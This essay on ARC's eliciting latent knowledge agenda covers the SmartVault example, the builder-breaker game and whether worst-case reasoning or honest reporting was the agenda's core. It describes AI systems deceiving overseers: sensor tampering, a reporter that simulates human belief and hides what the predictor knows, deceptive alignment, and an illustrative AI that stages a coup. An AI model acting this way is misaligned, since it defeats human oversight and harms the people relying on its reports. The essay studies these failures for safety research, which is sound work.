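# The core of the eliciting latent knowledge agenda and its turn to heuristic arguments

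## The problem ARC posed in 2021 and what it means for an agenda to have a core

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to answer questions with what it knows, including facts that people cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, posed the problem that December. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained it through one worked example and described, for each solution they had thought of, a case in which it could fail.

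Within a year ARC had moved to different methods. By 2026 its researchers were trying to estimate how a neural network behaves from its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Whether this later work continues the 2021 agenda or replaces it depends on what that agenda's defining commitment was. Settling this requires a clear description of the original problem and an account of what makes a research agenda the same agenda over time.

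### The SmartVault

The worked example is the SmartVault, an imaginary security system in a building that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators, which are the devices it uses to act on the room. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so the owner builds an AI to operate them.

This AI's main part is the predictor, a model that takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People judge a forecast good if it shows the diamond on its pedestal and bad if it shows an empty pedestal. Another model learns to imitate these judgements, and the system searches for actions whose forecast this model would judge good.

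The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the plan, and the best defence against a skilled thief may be far too complicated for a person to follow. This is also its weakness, because a search for plans whose videos look good can find plans that keep the diamond safe, but also plans that swap it for a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is gone. Making the cameras show a good outcome that has not happened is called sensor tampering, and a person who sees only the video will rate it as highly as real success.

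Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but give two reasons not to rely on them. First, extra sensors may stop working as a safeguard once the system is sophisticated enough, and nobody can be sure beforehand when that will happen. Second, an owner who keeps adding cameras to protect the diamond from the SmartVault itself is already competing with a machine that searches for ways to fool people. The owner could also refuse to use AI that picks plans people can't understand, but if such AI turns out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build it.

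ARC's alternative starts from the predictor. Suppose a plan ends with the diamond gone and the camera showing a false picture of it, and the predictor correctly forecasts that picture. It seems that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because without it the camera would have shown an empty pedestal. A single correct forecast would be weak evidence for this, since a predictor that did not represent the theft would also forecast a diamond. Accuracy across many complicated plans is stronger evidence. A model that also forecasts correctly what happens when the false picture fails, or when the theft goes wrong, has to track the picture and the diamond separately. The model then contains information about the diamond that the forecast video does not show.

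Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know" and rely on informal signs. The question must concern something straightforward in the outside world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The model must understand the question, for instance by being able to predict how people would use the words in it. Some feature of the model's computation must also closely track the fact, in a way that helps explain why the model predicts well. If a model meets these conditions but answers wrongly, they take this as strong evidence that it is failing to report what it knows. They deliberately set aside borderline cases because every approach they had considered already failed on clear ones.

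ARC sets a strict requirement for a solution. Given a model trained for an ordinary task, such as predicting video, a solution must supply a modified version that can also answer questions in natural language. The modified version must take a similar amount of computation to train, run about as fast, and do the original task about as well. It must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than some other answer. The limits on computation, speed and performance matter because developers would have a reason to use the original model if the honest one were much slower or weaker.

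### Two reporters with the same score

ARC proposes adding a part to the predictor, called the reporter, and training it to answer questions about what the predictor knows. The reporter shares the computation that the predictor uses to infer what is happening. Training the reporter requires questions with known answers, so the simplest strategy uses only scenes that people fully understand. In these scenes, a weak AI operates the vault, and any tampering it attempts is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

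In one example, a thief takes the diamond from its pedestal and leaves, all in view of the camera. A person who watches the video is asked whether the diamond is still in the room and writes "no". That answer is the label the reporter has to match.

ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which turns the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is, finds that it is outside the vault, and answers "no". ARC fears that the reporter will instead be a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the forecast video would believe and answers accordingly, without using the predictor's information about where the diamond is. A person would see an empty pedestal, so the human simulator also answers "no".

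Now suppose the thief first slides a screen showing a perfect picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor forecasts a video of a diamond at rest. The direct translator still locates the diamond outside the vault and answers "no". The human simulator predicts that a viewer would see nothing wrong and answers "yes". Training on scenes like this would not help, because the people labeling them would see the same false picture and also answer "yes".

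Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *v* the video it forecasts and *a* the actions, and assume that the predictor is right about the world. The direct translator computes *f(z)*. The human simulator computes *h(v, a)*, the answer a person would give after seeing the video and the actions. Since people write the labels, every label equals *h(v, a)*. Wherever people judge correctly, *f(z) = h(v, a)*, and both reporters match the label. The reporters disagree only where *f(z) ≠ h(v, a)*, that is, where appearances mislead people. If such a scene enters the training data, its label repeats the human mistake, so the human simulator matches it and training penalizes the direct translator for answering truthfully.

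Christiano and colleagues claim only that training might produce the human simulator, not that it would. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, could settle on either reporter, and the error gives no reason to expect the good one. The possibility of getting the human simulator is enough for them to reject the strategy, under a method they describe as a game between a "builder" who proposes strategies and a "breaker" who looks for cases where they fail.

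A direct translator is hard to specify because of ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a model uses to represent the world and the concepts people use. A person may think in terms of solid objects while the model represents the world as atoms. Or the model may forecast the distant future from principles about societies that never refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues find these tidy examples useful, but they do not expect a deep mismatch about physics. They worry far more about messy mismatches, in which parts of the model's reasoning do not correspond to any concept a person would recognise. As the two sets of concepts diverge, the direct translator can become more complicated, but the human simulator need not, because it only has to represent how people think.

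The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes this obstacle, learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, as the core difficulty. ARC was less certain in the longer document, writing that finding the right correspondence might be 50% of what remained hard about ELK, or 5%. It expected much of the rest to come from predictors that internally do their own learning or pursue their own goals.

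### What a core is

ARC's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the core difficulty of a problem with the core of a research agenda. Christiano and colleagues use the phrase "hard core" for the hardest part of ELK. At first they took this to be finding any training objective that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. They later came to think that several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of that difficulty, and they were no longer sure that ELK had a single fundamental difficulty. A hard core in this sense is an obstacle that researchers want to remove, whereas philosophers of science use the phrase for something that researchers refuse to give up.

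That usage comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, who explained it in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. Lakatos wanted to understand why good scientists so often keep a theory when observations go against it. He started from the fact that a theory like Newton's predicts hardly anything alone. To work out where a planet will appear, an astronomer needs the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, but also the masses and positions of nearby bodies and some account of how air and instruments affect the view. If the planet then turns up in the wrong place, the astronomer can deduce that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which.

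Newtonians decided not to blame Newton's laws when a prediction failed. Lakatos calls the claims that researchers protect by such a decision the hard core of a research programme. He calls the surrounding assumptions, which researchers will adjust or replace to save the core, the protective belt.

The discovery of Neptune is the classic case of that decision succeeding. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus kept straying from the path calculated from Newton's laws. Some astronomers wondered whether the law of gravitation was wrong. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier instead kept the law and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where that planet had to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin and found Neptune within about one degree of the predicted spot.

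Le Verrier later tried the same move on Mercury, whose orbit also drifts in a way that Newton's laws did not explain. He proposed a planet even closer to the sun, which astronomers looked for but never found. They still kept Newton's theory until they had Einstein's. Lakatos thought they were right to do so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016).

Both episodes changed the belt but not the core. Lakatos distinguishes them by the new predictions that the changes led to. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes yield no new predictions, or only ones that fail. Without such a standard, scientists could explain away any contrary evidence by changing the belt. Lakatos illustrates this with an invented astronomer whose predicted planet fails to appear.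 The astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments.

The verdict on a programme can change. Gholson and Barker (1985), in *Kuhn, Lakatos, and Laudan*, describe how the relativity programme stagnated in the 1940s and 1950s and revived when radio astronomers began to find new kinds of object, such as pulsars and quasars. Critics have complained that this leaves the scheme with no practical force, and Lakatos could give no rule for when to leave a degenerating programme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* points out. The lack of a rule is perhaps no great loss when judging an active research agenda, but it does mean that a few unproductive years cannot prove an agenda is finished.

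Lakatos concedes in a footnote that a programme's core forms slowly, through trial and error. A group's first major publication may therefore come too early to show what its core will be. He also distinguishes the core from the positive heuristic, a loose plan for what to work on next and how to improve the protective belt. A programme in trouble can sometimes recover through what he calls a "creative shift" in that plan, without changing its core. Someone who thinks ARC kept its agenda while changing almost everything about its daily work could use this distinction to defend that view.

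Larry Laudan thought it was a mistake to treat the core as fixed. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he replaced the research programme with the research tradition, a set of general assumptions about what a domain contains and how to investigate it. People in a tradition mostly adjust particular theories, but when no such adjustment solves a problem, they may also alter the deepest assumptions, changing as little as possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* gives the examples of some Aristotelians who gave up the doctrine that motion in a void is impossible and some Newtonians who gave up the demand that all matter have inertial mass. Absolute space and time were part of the untouchable core of Newtonian physics in the eighteenth century but not a hundred years later. Laudan saw no reason to say that any of these people had left their tradition.

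Laudan also saw nothing unusual or bad in a later theory that covers less than an earlier one, as Peter Godfrey-Smith notes in the lecture *Frameworks* (2020).

But if a tradition can give up any of its commitments, something else has to make it the same tradition throughout. A shared activity of solving problems is not enough, because all of science would then be a single tradition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Laudan's line between changing a tradition and replacing it looks arbitrary. John Worrall, who defended Lakatos's approach against Laudan, made a similar point about the methods of science, arguing that it is hard to see how anyone could measure change at all unless something stays fixed.

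Neither account applies to ARC without adjustment. Given Laudan's examples, we can't safely conclude that an agenda has ended because it lost one central commitment. But a continuous history isn't enough to show that it survived, since the same staff and a chain of papers, each building on the last, could connect two quite different agendas. Lakatos's standard of progress, the prediction of new facts, also needs adapting because ARC was looking for a training method rather than a theory that predicts observations. The closest equivalent to a new fact is a result that the earlier version of the work could not have produced, such as a theorem, an algorithm, or an experiment that comes out as the theory predicted.

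### Three tests and an outline of the turn

Evidence about an agenda's core comes from what its researchers said they were aiming at, what they gave up under pressure, and what they refused to give up.

Stated aims are the easiest evidence of an agenda's core to find, but probably the weakest, because an organisation can have several at once. In December 2021 ARC wanted to solve alignment in the worst case, to have models report what they know, and to find a training strategy that would make them do so. Any of these could be taken for the core, and ARC did not need to rank them while all three required the same work.

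On Lakatos's view, the parts of an agenda that researchers give up under pressure belong to its protective belt. The pressure has to come from the research itself, such as a counterexample, a failed attempt at a proof or a disappointing experiment. If a project lapses because someone changes jobs, that isn't evidence about whether it belonged to the core or the belt. Laudan also distinguishes accepting an idea, which is close to believing it, from pursuing it, which is deciding to work on it. A group can therefore stop pursuing a goal that it still accepts.

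The best evidence that an idea belongs to an agenda's core is that researchers keep it even when doing so makes their work harder. For decades, Newtonians kept the law of gravitation unchanged even though it could not explain a drift in Mercury's orbit. The equivalent at ARC would be keeping a requirement that repeatedly ruled out promising work.

If Laudan is right that cores can change, the answers may differ from year to year, so the dates matter. Christiano and colleagues had hoped to have made significant progress towards a solution, or gained a clear sense of why the problem is hard, by the end of 2022. The turn to heuristic arguments began just before then.

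- December 2021: ARC publishes the ELK report and invites other researchers to work on the problem.
- November 2022: ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags inputs on which a model's usual behaviour comes about for an unusual internal reason. It also publishes work on heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it.
- October 2024: ARC publishes work on low probability estimation, the task of estimating how often a model does something too rare to turn up in random tests.
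- 2025: ARC's work centres on conjectures about when explanations of a computation exist, and about whether estimates from its structure can match random sampling.
- Mid-2026: ARC is working on estimating the behaviour of neural networks from their weights.

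## The view that the core was worst-case reasoning

One view of the ELK agenda is that ARC was most deeply committed to a worst-case standard, under which a training strategy must work however training happens to shape the model's inner workings. On this view, getting a model to report what it knows was just the problem to which ARC was applying that standard in 2021, and another problem could have taken its place.

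The 2021 report gives this view some support. Christiano and colleagues write that they use the discussion of ELK to illustrate how ARC does research. They consider their work closely related to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, but they think the two differ mainly in method. Interpretability researchers mostly study how current models structure knowledge and try to scale up from there, while ARC wanted to recover a predictor's knowledge no matter how the predictor worked.

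### The builder–breaker game

Each round of the game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer the training questions.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
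5. The builder may argue that the case is implausible, either by asking for details until a contradiction turns up or by showing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, though the builder can often revise the description of the good reporter first. ARC hoped the game would end either with a strategy that survived every case anyone could think of and was ready for experiments, or with a single test case that defeated every strategy and made researchers doubt that ELK is possible.

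The breaker does not have to show that a test case is likely. In most of the report's cases, both the predictor and the people reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the observations, one can use the net to calculate how probable each value is. Christiano and colleagues expect real models to be much messier, but a strategy must still work in these cases because nothing in them is contradictory or physically impossible.

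ARC was looking for a strategy *S* that works in every plausible case *w*, or in logical notation, ∃*S* ∀*w* Works(*S*, *w*). Christiano had described the same way of working earlier, in *My research methodology* (2021), and a commenter there compared it to a family of search techniques in computer science. In these techniques, one picks a candidate, looks for a case that breaks it, adds that case to a list, looks for a candidate that handles everything on the list, and repeats until no breaking case exists. ARC has no way to establish that none exists, so in practice its standard is that people have tried hard to think of a failure and can't. Christiano hoped at best for convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, and did not expect a literal proof of safety.

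### A round with a human operator

The builder's first strategy, training on scenes that people fully understand, fails because of the human simulator. The builder next tries to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault's actuators and try to fool the people watching. The operator, rather than the observers, then writes the labels.

Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer checking for tampering thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer and loses points, while the direct translator gives the right one. In the notation used earlier, the labels match *f(z)* in some scenes where *h(v, a)* is wrong.

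The breaker replies that the operator knew something the observer had missed but could have understood. The breaker imagines a reporter that still reasons only from the forecast video and the actions, and only in human concepts, but far more thoroughly than any observer would. It checks all hundred flaws, finds the ninth and reports the tampering. Doing this perfectly would take an impossible amount of computation, so the breaker settles for a reporter that does the best inference it can.

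Such a reporter will sometimes miss the operator's trick. Christiano and colleagues argue that this happens only when the predictor has missed it too, in which case the direct translator also answers wrongly. No scene in the training data gives *f(z)* an advantage over *g(v, a)*, the new reporter's answer.

The two reporters give different answers when the SmartVault finds an attack that depends on something no person understands. In ARC's example, a fact about transistors lets the system corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator reports the tampering because the predictor represents it internally. The other reporter reports no tampering because nothing in human concepts indicates an attack.

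ARC rejected operator labels as a solution because of one imagined attack, although the labels are a good idea by most standards. They give correct answers in more situations than before, and anyone building a real SmartVault would have reason to use them.

### Why ARC asked for so much

ARC was afraid of running out of time. A method that works for AI of about human ability may fail soon after AI passes that level, particularly if it depends on AI being unable to outsmart people. Researchers may also get no clear warning, since the failure might be hard to study until the danger is close. If AI is advancing quickly by then, they will have little time to find a replacement. With a strategy that works for every model, they would not have to guess when their current method will stop working.

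ARC also thought that the worst-case problem might be easier to work on than the practical one. Learning how a strategy behaves in practice requires studying large, messy networks, but one good story about how it could fail is enough to reject it in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one. They can also study failures that present models are too weak to show. And if any strategy can win the game, looking only for one that does narrows the search early by ruling out most other ideas.

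Many machine learning researchers had told them that alignment theory lacks good feedback, and they shared much of this concern. They wanted the game to play the role that proof plays in theoretical fields and experiment plays in empirical ones. A strategy or counterexample could stay vague for a while, but it counted as a failure if whoever proposed it tried to make it precise and couldn't.

The standard also included the limit on computation. Ideally, the extra computation a solution needed would grow more slowly than the computation used to train the model. If it grew with the square root, for example, a model that took a hundred times as much computation to train would need only ten times as much extra computation, and the share of computation used for honesty would fall to a tenth of what it was.

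This limit decides some rounds. After the operator strategy fails, the builder suggests using AI assistants to teach people what the SmartVault knows. With no limit on computation, that might work. The breaker answers that an AI able to explain why a protein folds as it does could take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape, and that the same may hold for everything the SmartVault has learned. Christiano did not think theory alone could settle how expensive an aligned system would be. In *My research methodology* he notes that it matters a great deal whether it is 1.01 or 101 times as expensive, and that somebody would have to measure this.

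### The odds in 2021

ARC did not claim to know that a worst-case solution exists. In March 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. In December he gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the whole picture. His co-authors had different views. All three hoped for a lesser kind of progress by the end of 2022, which could be just learning why the problem is hard.

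Christiano was optimistic partly because worst-case alignment seemed to him more like a problem in mathematics or theoretical computer science than like messy engineering. In those fields, he thought, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to see why they can't. He had also felt fairly hopeless about worst-case alignment ten years earlier, but had since seen a series of ideas that looked practical. He still listed feasibility among his biggest concerns.

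The Newtonians whom Lakatos described protected laws they took to be true, whereas ARC protected a requirement it thought might be impossible to meet. That makes the requirement more like a decision about which answers to accept than a belief about AI. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe what they would do if they were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reported tampering. They thought measures like this could plausibly work for the straightforward cases of ELK, but still did not count them as a solution. If the core of an agenda is what researchers refuse to give up, this is the best evidence for the worst-case view. The evidence would be stronger if they had expected the measures to work everywhere, but they thought the measures would almost certainly fail for large models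 that do their own internal optimization.

### Possible failures and likely ones

A strategy that produces the direct translator in 999 out of 1,000 plausible cases loses the builder–breaker game because of the one case in which it fails. Someone who ranks strategies by their chance of success would still rate it very highly.

Orpheus16, who took part in ARC's ELK contest, made this complaint in a review under ARC's announcement on the online forum LessWrong. Orpheus16 thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment, and did not find the report's reasons for focusing on the worst case compelling. Orpheus16 also asked what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI in two years and still had no worst-case solution.

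Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, had published a more precise version of the objection in the same month as the ELK report. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) separates several reasons for assuming the worst, two of which he had been confusing until a few days before. If an AI is searching for a plan that will get past its overseers, it will probably find whatever they missed, so even a rare gap matters. But gradient descent doesn't search for dangerous models. If half of the models it might find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. The risk in training therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, and the existence of one is little evidence of that.

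The SmartVault involves both situations. Once the reporter is in place, the system searches for plans that people will rate highly, and that search will tend to find any blind spot the reporter has, so it is sensible to assume the worst there. The same reason does not apply to which reporter training produces. In step 4, the breaker shows only that training could produce a bad one, and Shlegeris's point applies to that step.

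ARC's reply starts from the fact that nobody knew how common the bad reporters were. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, but they had no argument that it would. Most ways of avoiding misalignment depend on what networks learn and how this changes with scale, and Christiano wanted an approach that would work whatever the facts about these turned out to be.

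Shlegeris himself uses cryptography to explain how pessimistic assumptions can also help solve problems. The inventors of public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew this is usually false, but a code that is secure against such an eavesdropper is also secure when nobody is listening. If no such code were possible, they would learn that privacy required some other method. ARC expected a similar benefit from a failed search for a solution, since people would at least learn what to measure as models improved and have strategies to try.

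This is a good reason for some people to work on the worst case, but a weaker reason to work on nothing else, because researchers could spend years finding one failure after another without reaching a solution or learning why there isn't one. Christiano seems to have agreed. He wanted theoretical and applied work to proceed in parallel, and guessed there was a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

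The standard also depends on what counts as plausible. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked in the comments on *My research methodology* how Christiano could tell when a failure story was good enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano answered that he treated a story as plausible until somebody showed otherwise. Shah pointed out that every algorithm would then be ruled out by one story, in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model has learned a rule that fails in it, and the circumstance arises. Christiano wanted more detail, such as what the rule was and why it would lead the model to kill people. He would keep adding details until a contradiction appeared or the story seemed plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah doubted his own ability to do it.

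The details of a story can change the verdict on it, at least for a while. Christiano once imagined an AI that predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms, then realised that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. That story failed, but he soon found a version with a less detailed model that caused the same problem.

When a failure story conflicts with something that seems true of the world, Christiano may also add an assumption and discard every story that violates it. The ELK report also mostly ignores mistakes in the labels, assumes that AI assistants honestly describe what they find, and disregards absurd reporters such as one that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana". In Lakatos's terms, these assumptions form a protective belt around the worst-case standard. ARC can change which cases count and still require a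 strategy to work in all of them, so the requirement is easier to keep than it first appears.

### A method older than the problem

Christiano published *My research methodology* nine months before the ELK report and applied its method there to three other proposals. The first was to train an AI on human judgements of forecast videos, which is essentially the SmartVault. It failed because the AI could fake the videos.

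The next family of methods gives the human judges help from AI. In iterated amplification, assistants break a hard judgement into smaller ones, and in debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. In Christiano's failure story, an AI might find its model of the world through a search too large to divide among assistants. People would then have no way to access the model's information about events off camera.

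The last was imitative generalization, which searches for a model that people can understand and use to make predictions themselves. The atom story was Christiano's objection to it. People might be able to predict every video with such a model and still not know how its low-level facts relate to anything they care about.

ELK came out of this sequence. Christiano and colleagues write that ontology mismatch emerged as the most obvious core difficulty for imitative generalization. They focused on it because Christiano thought the most severe difficulties were those that would remain even if debate and amplification worked as hoped. So the worst-case method helped find the problem as well as judge proposed answers to it.

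That history can support the view that the standard was ARC's deepest commitment, since it had already outlasted confidence in three proposals. It can equally support the view that the standard was never specific to ELK. Mathematicians require proof in both geometry and number theory, so the requirement doesn't identify which one someone is studying. The approach was also not unique to ARC. Christiano and colleagues relate it to a 2015 essay on foreseeing difficulties by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. They describe themselves as more interested in the daily process of research and more open to strange counterexamples, and they do not claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method.

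Still, the worst-case standard is a large part of what made ELK an open problem. Under a lower standard, the first strategy in the report might have been good enough, and researchers would naturally have tried it next. Christiano and colleagues observe that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to think either that ELK will be easy or that weaker AI, supervised with methods like debate, will be enough to reach safety. Neither group has much need for a theory of ELK. But the standard does not by itself explain why ARC chose to ask about knowledge.

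Readers valued the method highly. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, the announcement of the ELK report came fourth in LessWrong's review of posts from 2021, which began with 452 nominated posts and had 238 voters. One reviewer, Orpheus16, got most of the report's value from seeing the builder–breaker game in action. Vaniver also praised this, and thought readers might not appreciate how old the underlying problem was. A third reviewer called the report extremely thorough but stopped reading after the first few pages. In a review of *My research methodology*, Ben Pace thought that post was a better introduction to Christiano's work than the ELK report, which spends far more space on a single idea and conveys less of the overall research goal.

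What readers found useful is poor evidence of what ARC would have refused to give up. But Orpheus16's review does bring out a distinction that the worst-case view needs, between the game of trading proposals and counterexamples and the standard that a strategy must survive every counterexample. Orpheus16 admired the game and rejected the standard, which is consistent because a person can look for a strategy's weaknesses and then adopt it anyway. The game is a way of deciding what to work on next, so it is closer to what Lakatos called a positive heuristic than to a core. ARC's researchers could keep playing it for years after they had dropped the standard.

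## The view that the core was getting a model to report what it knows

In every round of the builder–breaker game, the two sides argue about whether some model would give a bad answer despite knowing better. On another view of the agenda, ARC's defining commitment was to prevent such answers, and the game was only its method. In the formula ∃*S* ∀*w* Works(*S*, *w*), this view places the core in "Works", while the worst-case view places it in "∀*w*", the demand that a strategy work in every plausible case.

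The 2021 report gives the view some support. Christiano and colleagues call their target "worst-case ELK", and the adjective would be redundant if ELK already included the worst-case standard. They also thought that people will somehow have to deal with AI systems that know crucial facts and don't disclose them, whether or not there is a worst-case solution. Nobody they had spoken to thought that ELK would be a real problem but that it would be fine to leave it unsolved. Other researchers took up the problem without the worst-case standard. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the problem on a project page as the lack of a surefire way to find out what models believe.

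### The conditions for success

The strict requirement described earlier comes from the formal problem statement in the report's appendix. The modified model must take about as much compute to train and run as the original, have a similar loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

A model that does not know where the diamond is can answer wrongly and still meet the last condition.

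These conditions do not mention a predictor, a camera or a reporter. According to a footnote, almost the same statement applies to any system trained by gradient descent that has picked up knowledge useful for its task, including agents that learn to act without forecasting video. So if the core is the goal, the SmartVault and the reporter belong to the protective belt.

### Plain questions and clear failures

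ARC restricted itself to "narrow" ELK, which covers questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

The answer is clearly wrong only if the case is a central example of its kind. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has obviously stolen it. If somebody replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, it is harder to say whether the diamond has been stolen, so the breaker should not rely on that case. People need to understand what it means for the diamond to be gone, but not how the theft worked.

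The informal signs of knowledge mentioned earlier come from a longer list in the appendix. Suppose the diamond is gone and the model answers "yes" when somebody asks whether it is in the room. The breaker's case is strong if all of the following hold:

1. The question is plainly about a fact in the outside world, both here and in the relevant training examples.
2. "Yes" and "no" are very different answers. If the question asks for a quantity, the error must be large compared with the uncertainty about it.
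3. The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, even in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where people could judge the answer and being right lowered its loss.
5. The fact matters to the model's original task, so that the best output depends on it.
6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this is part of what causes the model to do well.
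7. In this particular case, because of that same feature, the model's output fits the real world much better than it would fit a world where "yes" was the right answer.

The seventh sign is demanding. A single forecast of an untouched diamond would not show it, since that forecast fits either world equally well.

Christiano and colleagues do not claim that knowledge requires all seven items on the list, and they had no way to test for them in an arbitrary network. The list works for imagined cases because the breaker can specify what happens inside the model.

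According to the appendix on narrow elicitation, when people look safe on camera, ARC wants to know whether this is because they are safe, because the camera has failed, or because actors have replaced them. The model does not have to describe the true cause. Its answer may even attribute the scene to chance, as long as it does not endorse the ordinary explanation when that explanation is false.

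Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a man called Bob, who says "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. If a tiny machine has replaced part of Bob's brain and produced the word, it is clearly wrong to say he answered because he learned it at school. But if Bob picks 7 as a random number and tiny machines in his brain influenced the pick, ARC would accept "randomness" as the reason, because people had no better explanation for his choice that the machines could have made false.

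### What ARC wanted the answers for

ARC asks about knowledge because of its wider plan, which the report introduces with a deliberately silly example. In the example, the most efficient way to train very intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes that people rate from 1 to 10. An AI called Cakey learns to do this and, once it is clever enough, stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever.

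ARC hoped to get Cakey's skills without Cakey's aim, in four steps:

1. Use imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistance bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. The best instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". Solve ELK to connect whatever model of the world they contain with things people care about, such as whether anyone is alive.
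3. Have the assisted person use that model and that connection to score possible futures, favoring ones in which people are safe and still have their options open.
4. Train a new AI on those scores.

Christiano and colleagues thought that much of the plan's difficulty was in the second step. They also thought that narrow answers might be enough for the whole plan. This is surprising, because the third step seems to require knowing how good a future is, which is far outside narrow ELK.

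The proposal lets people put off the hard questions. A person considers only what would happen to them over the next day in each future the AI is considering, such as whether they get dinner. From all these futures, they choose whom they would most trust to decide next, either a version of themselves or someone else. The AI predicts this choice, then predicts whom the chosen person would choose, and so on through a long chain. It then takes the action that it predicts the last person would like best. Nobody in the chain has to judge more than a short stretch of time, and the later members may understand things that nobody understands now.

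Under this plan, plain questions to the AI would not reveal every problem. Suppose a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer could ask about every day in between and find nothing wrong. ARC hoped to handle this by comparing many futures that had looked equally good beforehand, since the viewer would reject paperclips in nearly all of them. But that requires asking the AI about things that could have happened but didn't, which Christiano and colleagues concede may go beyond ELK. The plan also would not by itself rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves other aims it will pursue later. Christiano and colleagues expected the techniques that solved ELK to help, because both problems require training to select an honest model over another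 with the same loss.

The plan was rough, as ARC acknowledged, but it shows that ARC had a use for the answers themselves. A person scoring futures in step 3 has to find out whether the people in them are alive, and a better general understanding of the network is no substitute unless it answers that question.

I think getting a model to report what it knows could be the core of the ELK agenda even if ARC would readily give up ELK for a different route to safe AI. The plan can also be used to argue against this view, because it makes ELK a means to an end, but I think that only bears on how central ELK is to ARC.

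 ARC could have good reasons to leave ELK behind, and the ELK agenda would still have ended.

### Whether the goal can stand without the method

ARC lists defining "honesty" among the problems that ELK leaves out. Christiano and colleagues did not expect a formal definition of ELK until somebody had solved it, and until then human judgment would decide whether a model really knew something. What counted as reporting knowledge therefore depended partly on which failures the players of the game could recognise.

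Abram Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, accepts that leaving knowledge undefined made sense, but suspects that a solution may need a definition. Demski tries the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, which says that someone knows a claim if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. For ELK, Demski reduces this to a high correlation between a fact and the reporter's answer. He warns that a correlation found in training may not hold once the system is in use, which is how the human simulator fails.

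A more recent attempt states the goal without the game. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, which assigns probabilities given what the agent observes. An answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if no other value *ŷ* is more probable by the agent's own lights:

Pr(*Y = y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y = ŷ* | observations), for every *ŷ*.

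Honesty in this sense is different from truth. If a football referee wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes and so overrules a correct call, the referee is honest but mistaken.

Friedl and colleagues get this definition by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. That assumption removes ontology mismatch, the difficulty ARC spent most of its report on. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

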